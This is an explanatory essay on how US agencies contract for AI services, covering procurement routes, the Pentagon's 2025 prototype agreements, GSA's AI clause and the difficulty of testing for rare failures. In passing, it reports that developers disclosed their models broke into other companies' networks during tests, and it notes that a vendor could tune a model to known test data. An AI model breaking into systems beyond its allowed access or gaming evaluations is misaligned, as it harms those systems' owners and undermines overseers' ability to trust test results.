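# Government contracts for AI services: control over safety, provider independence and oversight

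## What is a purchase-of-service contract for AI?

In a purchase-of-service contract, a government pays an outside provider to deliver a defined service. Governments have bought job training, child care and rehabilitation this way for decades, and they now buy advanced AI in much the same way. The developer (the company that trains the model) normally keeps ownership of it, and the agency pays to use it. In 2025, for example, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since that September) made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The figure comes from *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, an article in Washington Technology by the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman.

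Scholars of public administration define purchase-of-service contracts broadly. Amirkhanyan, Kim and Lambright (2007), in *Putting the Pieces Together*, use Steven Kelman's definition, in which a private entity promises, in exchange for money, to deliver products or services to an agency or to other people on the government's behalf. A government that wants AI to serve public ends can also use other instruments, which divide goals, risk and control differently.

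| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who bears the risk | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-of-service contract | The government, in terms it agrees with the provider | Both sides, in shares that depend on the terms | The provider, within the terms |
| Grant | The recipient, within a programme that the government funds | Mostly the government, which pays even if the work fails | The recipient |
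| Regulation | Each firm, within limits that the state sets for all firms | The firm | The firm, within the limits |
| Public ownership | The government | The government | The government's own staff and managers |

A US service contract divides financial risk between the provider and the agency. Most federal buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook that the government has been rewriting since 2025. Under Part 12 of the new text, published on the *FAR Overhaul* website, agencies must use fixed prices for commercial services as far as practicable and may not agree to reimburse the provider's costs. If a provider's computing bill doubles under a fixed-price contract, the provider therefore absorbs the increase. However, under the standard commercial clause in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), a provider is not liable for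 consequential damages (the further losses that a defect causes) once the agency has accepted the service, unless an express warranty covers them. If an accepted AI service misjudges benefit claims, the agency and the claimants are likely to bear much of the resulting cost.

The government also keeps political responsibility. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Presidential Transition Memorandum No. 6* (2001) avoids the common phrase "contracting out" because the word "out" might suggest that the government's ultimate responsibility has shrunk.

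### The principal-agent problem

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for it, and the agent has somewhat different interests and knows more about its own work. Here the government is the principal and the provider is the agent. Before signing a contract, the government has trouble telling a careful developer from a careless one, because the careless one can describe its testing just as persuasively. After signing, the government cannot see how much effort the provider puts into the parts of the job that nobody measures.

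One common response is to pay for results. *Service Contracting with Nonprofit and For-Profit Providers* (Frumkin, 2002) describes rehabilitation contracts that paid providers a small fee when each client started and the balance only after the client completed the programme. This moved the financial risk of failure from the agency to the provider, but it also gave providers a reason to choose the least disabled clients and neglect the rest, a practice called "creaming". An AI contract could go wrong in a similar way. An agency can easily measure downtime and price per query, and a provider paid on those measures has little reason to spend more on tests for rare and dangerous failures.

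The other response is for the buyer to know more. Amirkhanyan and colleagues draw on the political scientist Donald Kettl's idea of the "smart buyer", an agency that knows what service it wants, whom to buy it from and how good it turned out to be. They also report a worry in the procurement literature that agencies lose specialised expertise once they stop doing the work themselves, and then monitor it less well.

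The US rules on commercial buying do little to close this gap. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, agencies must rely on the contractor to do all the inspection and testing needed before it presents a service. They generally may not demand technical information about commercial software unless the public customarily receives it. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation concludes that Part 12 is poorly suited to making developers disclose how they trained a model, including its training data and audit logs. Agencies keep the right to inspect or test the delivered service, which can reveal a good deal about how a model behaves but much less about how the developer made it.

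### The main US routes

Contractors restrict what the government does with their products all the time, Tillipman writes in the Washington Technology article. She says the extent depends on how the agency buys, the type of contract and the terms the two sides negotiate. For AI, many of the restrictions are in the provider's usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with the model. Tillipman describes five common ways agencies buy.

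The most common type is a commercial purchase under FAR Part 12, in which the agency buys AI much as it would buy any other software. Agencies must buy commercial services when these meet their needs, and must accept the licence customarily offered to the public if it is consistent with federal law and otherwise satisfies the government's needs. Any wider right to use the software requires the provider's agreement and often an extra payment. The provider's usage policy therefore applies by default, and the agency has to negotiate any exceptions. The agency still has some leverage, because it can decide that the standard licence does not meet its needs and buy elsewhere, or add its own clause through a formal exception called a deviation. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed permanent rules for this part in September 2026. Additional software rights would still need mutual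 agreement under the proposal, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

Many agencies add an AI feature such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini to a software licence they already hold, without signing a separate AI contract. The terms of the existing agreement then cover the AI. To get different terms for the AI, an agency would have to reopen the whole deal, so the vendor's default terms usually apply. Agencies probably have the least bargaining power in this arrangement, because they may already depend on the same vendor for their everyday office software.

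Under the GSA Schedule, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates master agreements with suppliers, and other agencies place orders under them. If the master agreement includes the provider's usage policy, the ordering agency generally cannot override it. However, GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2026) allows a supplier to revise its licence terms after the award without the government's agreement only if the revision is not material, and it counts any change to the government's rights as material. If a developer added a new prohibition to its usage policy during a contract, the prohibition would not bind the agency until the government signed the change. Central terms may soon cover more purchases. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) explains that the September proposals would make agencies use designated government-wide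 contracts, where suitable ones exist, before creating new ones.

Negotiated purchase under FAR Part 15 gives an agency the most freedom within the FAR to write its own terms on usage, data and transparency. It is also slow and requires a lot of procedure, so agencies often avoid it for AI. The FAR Council has proposed loosening that procedure. National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026) notes that, under the proposal, a contracting officer could negotiate more than once with one bidder without doing the same for every other bidder. This might make it easier to agree on tailored AI terms.

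Other transaction agreements are not subject to the FAR. The government uses them mainly for research and prototypes, and the Pentagon's four AI agreements of 2025 took this form. Nearly every term is negotiable, so an agency can secure broad usage rights and a provider can add restrictions. As Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, these agreements do not fall under the Contract Disputes Act, which gives federal contractors a standard procedure for claims. The parties have dispute procedures and termination rights only if they negotiated them. Because so few terms apply by default, the result depends more on how much each side needs the deal than it does under any other type of contract.

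Tillipman argues that agencies buying quickly on commercial terms struggle to obtain audit rights, transparency and protection against dependence on one supplier, and that attention to companies restricting the government has obscured this more serious problem. The argument is convincing for commercial purchases and licence additions, where the rules favour the vendor's defaults. It applies less well to other transaction agreements, where the Pentagon was free to ask for all of these protections. In January 2026 the department's leadership instead used its bargaining position to order that its AI service contracts include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use the AI for every purpose the law permits.

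### Direct sales and sales through an integrator

A government can buy an AI model from its developer or from an integrator, a company that builds another firm's model into its own product. The Pentagon has used Anthropic's model Claude under both arrangements. Anthropic had a two-year prototype agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025, and the military also used Claude on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the data company Palantir.

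In a direct sale, the agency and the developer sign a single agreement. The agency can ask the developer for test results or for a change in what the model refuses to do, and the developer can hold the agency to any usage restrictions in the agreement. A sale through an integrator usually involves two agreements, one between the agency and the integrator and another between the integrator and the developer. The developer's usage policy binds the integrator, but it may not bind the agency unless the integrator has written it into its agreement with the agency. If the government wants the developer to meet a safety requirement, it needs a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to impose contract terms on its subcontractors.

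Under this arrangement, the agency also has to monitor the integrator and rely on it to monitor the developer. The developer, in turn, may be unable to see how its model is used. Tillipman argues that enforcing restrictions in practice depends on the technical controls a developer can maintain once its model runs in a government system or on another company's platform. Tillipman adds that outsiders cannot judge whether a published restriction is enforceable without knowing the contract structure, which companies do not always disclose. OpenAI, for instance, announced its Pentagon deal in February 2026 without identifying the type of contract.

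### Ending a contract and ordering changes

The US government reserves the right to end a commercial contract, or any part of it, for its "sole convenience", even when the provider has done nothing wrong, whereas a private customer who abandons a contract early can expect to pay for breaking it. Lawyers call the government's right termination for convenience. Under the Department of Energy text, the provider must stop work immediately and make its subcontractors stop. The provider then receives the percentage of the price that matches the work already performed, plus reasonable charges that it can show resulted from the termination. The formula excludes the profit it expected to earn on the remaining work.

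The Section 809 Panel, which Congress set up to review defence procurement, acknowledged that this power to terminate is not necessarily standard commercial practice, but argued that the government must be able to respond to a new threat or a changed mission without first negotiating its way out of a contract. A provider in a strong bargaining position could still try to soften the clause, because Part 12 allows the termination paragraph to be tailored to commercial custom. For non-commercial purchases, the FAR Council (2026) has proposed giving contractors 90 days, down from a year, to submit a settlement proposal after such a termination, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

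A change order is a written instruction, signed only by the government's contracting officer, that alters the work within the scope of the contract. Under Part 43 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, the contractor must normally carry on with the work as changed, and the two sides negotiate an adjustment to the price or schedule. Tillipman cites this power, along with termination for convenience, as a reason the government is not an ordinary customer. But the government lacks this power in most AI purchases. The standard commercial clause allows changes only by written agreement of both parties, and Public Contracting Institute's *May the Clause Be With You 2024 Episode II* (2024) describes it as the only changes clause in the FAR that gives the government no unilateral power. Under an other transaction agreement, the government can order changes only if the parties agreed that it could.

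An agency that dislikes a usage policy in a commercial contract therefore cannot simply order the provider to drop it, but it can threaten to leave. That threat is stronger the more the provider needs the revenue and the more easily the agency could manage without the model. Providers have less freedom to leave. Under the GSA clause, a provider that believes an agency has broken the agreement must generally keep fulfilling the contract while it pursues its claim.

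### Control, independence and oversight

Tillipman calls the present US approach "regulation by contract". Rules on the military use of AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual companies, which bind only the parties that signed them. Much therefore depends on whether contract terms give a government useful control over a developer's safety practice, meaning how it trains, tests, secures, releases and monitors its models beyond what one customer receives. They may not, because the developer makes many of its most important safety decisions before an agency buys the service, and makes them for all its customers at once. An agency could still make certain tests or reports a condition of payment if it knew enough to specify them and check the results.

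The long-term effects of the relationship on both parties are also unclear. A provider is independent to the extent that it can set its own research and safety priorities, refuse work and criticise its customer without severe harm to its business. Frumkin found that in human services, where public money was a large share of providers' income, contracting decisions shaped which kinds of organisation remained in the field. Oversight means scrutiny by regulators, auditors, legislatures and courts, both of providers and of the government's own use of AI. It could also suffer if officials come to depend on a company they should be checking. These concerns may conflict, because a customer with enough leverage to make a developer test its models more carefully could use the same leverage to make it remove a safeguard.

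## How can a contract set deliverables and priorities?

A government usually starts with a broad aim, such as helping people understand which benefits they can claim. It is hard to tell whether a provider has met such a broad aim, so the buyer has to turn it into terms that someone can check. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions.

### From an aim to contract terms

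The agency begins by describing the work. A statement of work lists the provider's tasks and often how to do them. A statement of objectives gives only the results the agency wants and lets bidders propose the rest. A performance work statement sets measurable results, such as correct answers to 93% of questions, and leaves the method to the provider. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a White House memorandum known as M-25-22, encourages civilian agencies to use objectives and performance statements for AI, because a statement of work can include unnecessary or overly restrictive requirements. Leaving the method open makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but it also leaves the provider more of the choices that affect safety.

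The agency then lists the deliverables, which for the benefits assistant might be the working system, a report on how the provider tested it and a monthly log of complaints. Each deliverable needs an acceptance test. For example, the agency could require the assistant to answer at least 930 of 1,000 questions correctly, with the agency's own caseworkers choosing the questions and marking the answers. If the contract requires only that the assistant be "accurate", the two sides will probably argue about what that means after the agency has spent most of the money.

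Service levels apply once the system is running. A promise of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and the provider might refund part of the fee if downtime exceeds that.

The contract also sets when the agency pays. With milestone payments, the agency releases part of the price each time the provider completes a defined stage, such as a prototype, a passed acceptance test or six months of reliable service. With task orders, the two sides agree on general terms first and the agency orders individual pieces of work later. An option lets the agency extend the contract on agreed terms. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a daily list of military awards, includes examples of task orders and options. The Navy committed no money when it signed a $17 million software contract with Ternion, because it commits funds with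 each task order. The Defense Logistics Agency used an option to extend a contract for patient monitors by five years.

Contract terms can leave out much of what a policy aims for. In 2025 President Trump ordered that large language models bought by federal agencies be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes the templates that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 to carry out the order. They tell vendors which documents to submit and offer wording for the statement of work. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that the guidance also includes a term giving contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to break the rules. Officials can check whether a document or reply arrived on time much more easily than whether a model is truth-seeking.

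### Paying for effort, outputs or outcomes

A buyer can pay for a provider's effort by covering its hours or costs. In July 2025, the Air Force gave BAE Systems a $172 million task order for systems engineering on "cost-plus-fixed-fee" terms, under which the government reimburses the provider's costs and adds a set fee. These terms suit work that nobody can specify in advance, such as research into new ways of testing a model. The provider earns its fee even if the research finds nothing, so the agency needs staff who can judge whether the work was competent. Agencies generally can't buy AI this way because of the fixed-price rule for commercial services.

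Paying for outputs means paying for things the provider hands over. The Navy agreed to pay L3Harris $34 million for 31 sets of bomb racks, which an inspector can count and examine. An AI provider's outputs might include a customised model, a million answered queries or a safety report. Officials can confirm that they have received a safety report, but a thin report can satisfy the contract unless the contract specifies what the report must contain.

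Outcomes are closest to what the government wants. The benefits agency could pay more if claimants made fewer mistakes on their forms. However, the result would also depend on the forms, the agency's staffing and any change in the law, none of which the provider controls. The provider might also steer difficult claimants elsewhere, as the rehabilitation providers in Frumkin's study had reason to do. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider carefully whether an incentive's metrics match the outcomes they want and can measure baseline performance. If the benefits agency didn't count claimants' mistakes before it bought the assistant, it will have trouble showing that the assistant reduced them.

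Paying for outcomes is especially hard when the outcome is preventing a rare disaster. If a careless provider would cause a serious leak of claimants' records about once in 20 years, a three-year contract will probably end without one, and the agency would then pay a careful provider and a careless one the same bonus.

### How a contract sets priorities

When a provider has many obligations and limited staff, the agency can influence which ones it puts first by how it divides the contract price. A $10 million contract might assign $6 million to keeping the service running, $3 million to accuracy and $1 million to safety testing. If proper safety testing would cost $2 million, a provider concerned only with what it earns from this contract would do better to skip it and lose the $1 million. The agency could instead make every payment conditional on passing the safety test, which would put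 the full $10 million at risk. The provider would then have a much stronger reason to do the testing, but officials may hesitate to fail a provider over a small shortcoming and lose a service they need.

A contract can set deadlines to establish what the provider must finish first. It can also reserve computing capacity so that the agency's queries do not wait behind other customers' when demand is high. It can name particular staff and require the agency's consent before the provider moves them to other work. Expert time is scarce at AI companies, so a contract that names safety testers could affect priorities more than one that only requires safety in general terms. OpenAI's amended February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon requires the company to place engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its system. The engineers can work in combatant commands and other "warfighting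 support settings", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

The Pentagon's clearest statement of priorities for AI purchases is about speed. In the January 2026 AI strategy memorandum of the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the department's central AI programmes, to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the military could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The memorandum also orders monthly reports on deployment speed and ties future funding mainly to how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions.

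Agencies have good reasons to want new models quickly, since a newer model may be safer as well as more capable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake whichever company made it, because that model might have fallen behind the most advanced ones. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes an official who could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a commercial AI subscription.

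Still, a month is a short time to find out. The same memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also asks leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment there, so the phrase could refer to models that behave in unintended ways or to offices that have not agreed on a plan.

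In practice the Pentagon has often moved more slowly than this. When it launched GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal, in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini there. In June 2026, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that ChatGPT was due in a few weeks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that both models arrived on August 31. The delay does not directly test the 30-day target, because adding a new supplier to a secure network is harder than updating a model already on it. But it suggests that an order from senior leaders is not enough to produce the security approvals and technical work that deployment requires.

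### The Pentagon's prototype agreements of 2025

The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI in June 2025 and those with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. According to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), each agreement was worth up to $200 million and would help the department develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks.

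The ceiling is the most the government could spend, and it committed far less. According to the official notices, these were fixed-amount agreements for prototypes, and the government obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 under each at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a database of federal awards, still showed only about $2 million obligated under OpenAI's agreement, although its end date had moved to June 2027. Small initial commitments are common in military contracting. The Air Force, for example, committed $15,000 when it signed a $464 million maintenance contract for one of its bases that July. But with so little committed, most of the AI companies' reward lay in future orders, which gave them a reason to please the government well beyond the written deliverables.

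For more than a year the public knew little about those deliverables. The Intercept then sued for the records and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Their engineers and policy experts would also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. They would brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the department's plans for adopting AI. Google would lead seminars on responsible use and report on the AI tactics of US adversaries. In return, the companies could receive military test datasets and briefings on missions and threats.

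A customer that supplies tests and describes its problems has some influence on a developer's research, and can shape what the developer builds, even if the contract gives the customer no formal power to direct that research. The contracts mention refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In its announcement, Anthropic promised prototypes adapted to the department's data.

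The deliverable closest to safety practice was a series of "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The companies would predict which dangers their upcoming models might pose, so the Pentagon could prepare and avoid surprises. According to the contracts, the companies were suited to this because they were skilled at forecasting and knew what was coming next.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was "a very concerning development". She argued that the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have stressed risks that suit their own interests, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. In her view, a company that reports on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and independent assessment would serve the public better. She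 also doubted that the companies were fit to design safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, and it would be a serious mistake to treat a developer's forecast as proof that its model is safe. But the government might still want the forecasts, because in her own example the public learned about the break-ins from the developers. A developer usually knows its unreleased models better than anyone else does, even when it lets outside testers try them before release. The larger weakness may be in how the contracts define the deliverable. The Intercept's account gives no standard for judging a forecast, though the redactions may hide one. Without a standard, a company can fulfil the term by presenting any forecast, whatever its quality. The Pentagon could have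 asked for specific predictions with probabilities, had outside experts review them, and scored them a year later.

The checks made before the awards are also unclear. In August 2025, reporters asked the CDAO how it had vetted the four models. A defence official replied that the department was applying "risk management practices" and would assess risks during the prototyping, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's joint AI centre, said the official should simply have promised to work with the companies on testing. Khlaaf pointed out that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than these awards did, and that independent assessment has long been a core requirement for military systems. Testing during a prototype project is reasonable if the results can still stop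 the project, but people may come to rely on the prototype before testing is finished.

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables. The government redacted their descriptions, but one became public and is in dispute. An amended OpenAI document listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not include it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version and later withdrew the confirmation. The version signed on February 27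 keeps the heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is redacted. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed a deliverable that would have reduced a safeguard, and the company had enough bargaining power to refuse it.

### What civilian agencies must ask for

M-25-22 gives civilian agencies a more demanding list. It covers contracts solicited from the end of September 2025 onward, and older contracts once an agency uses an option to extend them. It does not cover intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system, and therefore excludes much of the Pentagon's most dangerous use. It also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

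The memorandum requires AI contracts to settle who owns the data and the intellectual property, protect privacy and make it practical to change suppliers. Vendors need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data. The memorandum adds requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects, such as whether someone receives a government benefit. Our imaginary agency's assistant might not count as high-impact if it only explained the rules, but it would if caseworkers began to decide claims mainly on its answers.

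The terms on testing matter most for safety. A contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. The agency must use test data that it has defined itself. The data should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor, so that the vendor can't tune its model to the test. This is hard when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because every test question passes through those servers. The memorandum suggests that agencies consider testing systems on their own networks, which would help if the vendor agreed to install the model there.

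The Office of Management and Budget encourages, but does not require, agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version and return to the previous version if the new one falls short. Without these terms, a provider that updates its model every month could replace the system that passed the acceptance test with one that nobody at the agency has tested. Agencies could also include a standard for dangerous failures, but they would need a way to measure compliance.

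### Why accuracy is easier to buy than rare-event safety

Suppose the benefits assistant answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, a measured accuracy of 95%. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. That is precise enough for a contract, because if the agency requires 930 correct answers, a system with a true accuracy of 95% will pass more than 99% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 90% will almost never pass.

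Now suppose the agency also worries about a dangerous failure, such as the assistant revealing one claimant's medical records to another. It runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no such failure. A system that fails at a rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)^1,000 of passing every trial, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The agency therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a rate of about 3,000 leaks in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a test with no failures is three divided by the number of trials.

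| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The agency would need about three million trials without a leak to rule out a rate above one leak per million uses. If it also wanted each new model within 30 days of release, it would have to run and mark 100,000 trials a day. Software can do much of this, but the marking software must catch nearly every leak. The agency would also have to repeat the test whenever a model changed substantially.

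A small test also gives the provider little reason to improve. A system that leaks records once in 10,000 uses will pass the 1,000-trial test about 90% of the time, and one that leaks once in a million uses will pass 99.9% of the time. If a $1 million milestone payment depends on the test, a provider that makes its system a hundred times safer in this way gains only about $94,000 on average. The work could easily cost more than that, and the provider might sensibly spend the money on something the agency can measure. Allowing retries weakens the test further, because a system that leaks once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing on a single try but a 75% chance of passing at least once in three.

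These calculations are reliable only if the test cases resemble real use. A hostile user trying to extract records will make requests that no ordinary sample contains, so the leak rate during an attack could be far higher than the measured rate.

The agency can run fewer trials if it knows which types of request are dangerous. If leaks happen only when a user claims to be a relative, and one use in 1,000 is of that type, then 3,000 trials of such requests without a leak support the same conclusion as three million ordinary trials without one. Good risk forecasts could therefore be very useful, because testers would know where to look. But this approach depends on having listed every dangerous type of request, and the test would miss failures that nobody predicted.

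A contract can easily set a target for refusals. If a model declines 5% of an agency's requests, 1,000 trials will measure that rate as precisely as they measure accuracy, and the contract could require the provider to reduce it to 1%. But the harm that some of those refusals prevent may be too rare to appear in any affordable test. An agency that relied only on measurable terms could therefore buy a less cautious model without detecting the added risk of harm.

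For rare dangers, an agency will often do better to specify precautions than a failure rate. It can require that the assistant access medical records only after a caseworker approves the request, and that the provider report every suspected leak within a day and keep the previous model ready to restore. Agency staff can test each precaution directly before paying, although these tests would not show how often the model itself fails.

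## What do governments' standard AI clauses require?

Many agencies lack the staff to write precautions like these into every AI contract. A standard clause reduces this work because lawyers draft it once and contracting officers insert it into every contract of a given type. The main US example is clause 552.239-7001 of the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), the rules that GSA adds to the FAR for its own contracts. Other agencies order through GSA's master agreements, so the clause can affect purchases across the federal government.

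GSA released a first draft on March 6, 2026, a heavily revised draft on June 17 and the final version on September 28. The final clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", one that covers a whole category of contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, which would include another public comment period.

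The clause applies to new GSA solicitations that meet its conditions, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, tells them to give the contractor "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value, for such a change. GSA also planned to add the clause to its Schedule agreements in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

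### From the March draft to the final clause

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a great deal of control over how it used a model. The government would have had a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and the system could not have refused a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". But the draft would not have required anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. A provider would probably have had to lift a usage rule or switch off a separate filter, but it could have kept refusals that came from the model's training. The agency and the contractor could have agreed to change the licence in an individual order.

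The draft also required "American AI Systems" and banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. AI products commonly include open-source software with contributors in many countries, so a strict reading would have excluded a large part of the market.

GSA dropped the ban and narrowed the licence in June. The law firm Crowell & Moring compares the first two drafts in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and describes these changes as a response to strong objections from industry. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, quotes the June draft and criticises it paragraph by paragraph in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Mondaq (2026) compares the June draft with the final clause.

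| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a large language model (LLM) will process government data, except common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Licence to use | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work in the contract | A licence to use the LLM, with no reported widening since June |
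| Provider's commercial terms | The clause overrides any that conflict | The clause overrides any that conflict | The clause overrides any that conflict, including online click-through terms |
| Foreign components | Banned | Contractors must maximise their use of US-controlled LLMs, but may use incidental foreign components that pose no security or control risk | Contractors must maximise their use of systems developed and run in the US, and disclose changes made for a foreign government |
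| Neutrality or accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | An absolute duty to ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" to make the LLM prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | The contractor answers for any other company whose AI it uses | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Terms for subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
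| Trade secrets | No exemption, though the government must keep documents confidential | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets | Contractors keep existing technology and need not explain a model's internal reasoning in its activity records |
| Liability | Uncapped costs of removing the AI after termination for breaking the neutrality rules | The same costs, but only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, with a cap set in each contract | Removal costs after termination for cause, up to 25% of the affected order |

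Both the March and June versions of the clause overrode conflicting commercial terms, so the effect of a provider's usage policy depended on the licence. In March, the licence would have taken precedence over a usage policy that prohibited a lawful use. The June draft limited the government to the model's commercially available features, as far as the contract needed them, so an ordinary usage restriction might no longer have conflicted with the clause. Mondaq reports three changes to the intellectual property terms after June, all favouring contractors. GSA therefore seems to have moved away from "any lawful use" in the same year that the Pentagon's leaders ordered it for military AI contracts.

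The final scope is narrower than the June draft's in most respects, because it excludes AI that a contractor uses only in its own back office. But it expressly covers LLM-enabled document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft exempted an LLM inside a common product such as a word processor. This could matter a good deal for agencies that add an AI assistant to an existing office software licence, since they have little power to negotiate their own terms. Much will depend on whether contracting officers treat the AI in such a product as a "material feature" or as incidental.

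The change to flow-down matters most for control over safety practice. Suppose an integrator sells our benefits agency an assistant, a cloud company hosts the model, and the developer that trained the model never receives claimants' questions. The June draft set separate terms for the developer. Under the final clause, the integrator must pass terms to the cloud company, which handles the agency's data, but apparently not to the developer. Nvidia had asked for this approach, and Will quotes its argument that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is sensible for protecting records, but the developer would have no duties under the clause in this example, even though it made most of the decisions that determine how safe the model is.

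The final clause also distinguishes fully open models, which have public architecture, weights, code and training data, from open-weight models, which have public weights but not public training code and data. Contractors need not pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models or open-source components, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders who can see only the weights will find it harder to learn how the developer trained the model and whether a foreign government influenced it.

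### The federal "unbiased AI" rules

The neutrality terms began with the "unbiased AI principles" in President Trump's July 2025 order on ideologically neutral models. GSA officials linked their purchases to this policy that August, when they added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the GSA Schedule. Josh Gruenbaum, who led GSA's buying service, said GSA was looking for models that put truthfulness first and were free from ideological bias, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

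In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to revise their buying policies and required AI contractors to supply more documents and disclosures. Agencies then applied this guidance through their own instructions, such as the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter 2026-05* (2026), which took effect when it was issued on May 8.

GSA's March draft required "commercial efforts" to make an AI system truthful and neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. In June GSA removed the example but made the duty stricter by saying that the contractor "must ensure" the model follows the principles. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that no available model can guarantee truthful answers every time, and that nobody can test objectively whether a model is "neutral". It added that a model's neutrality depends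 mainly on its training. An integrator that configured its product correctly could therefore still have had to pay to remove a model whose developer had made it biased.

These objections are convincing, because the June draft set no measurable accuracy level, unlike the benefits agency's acceptance test. The Coalition suggested using measurable criteria or an established testing framework, but GSA chose a less strict duty. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete.

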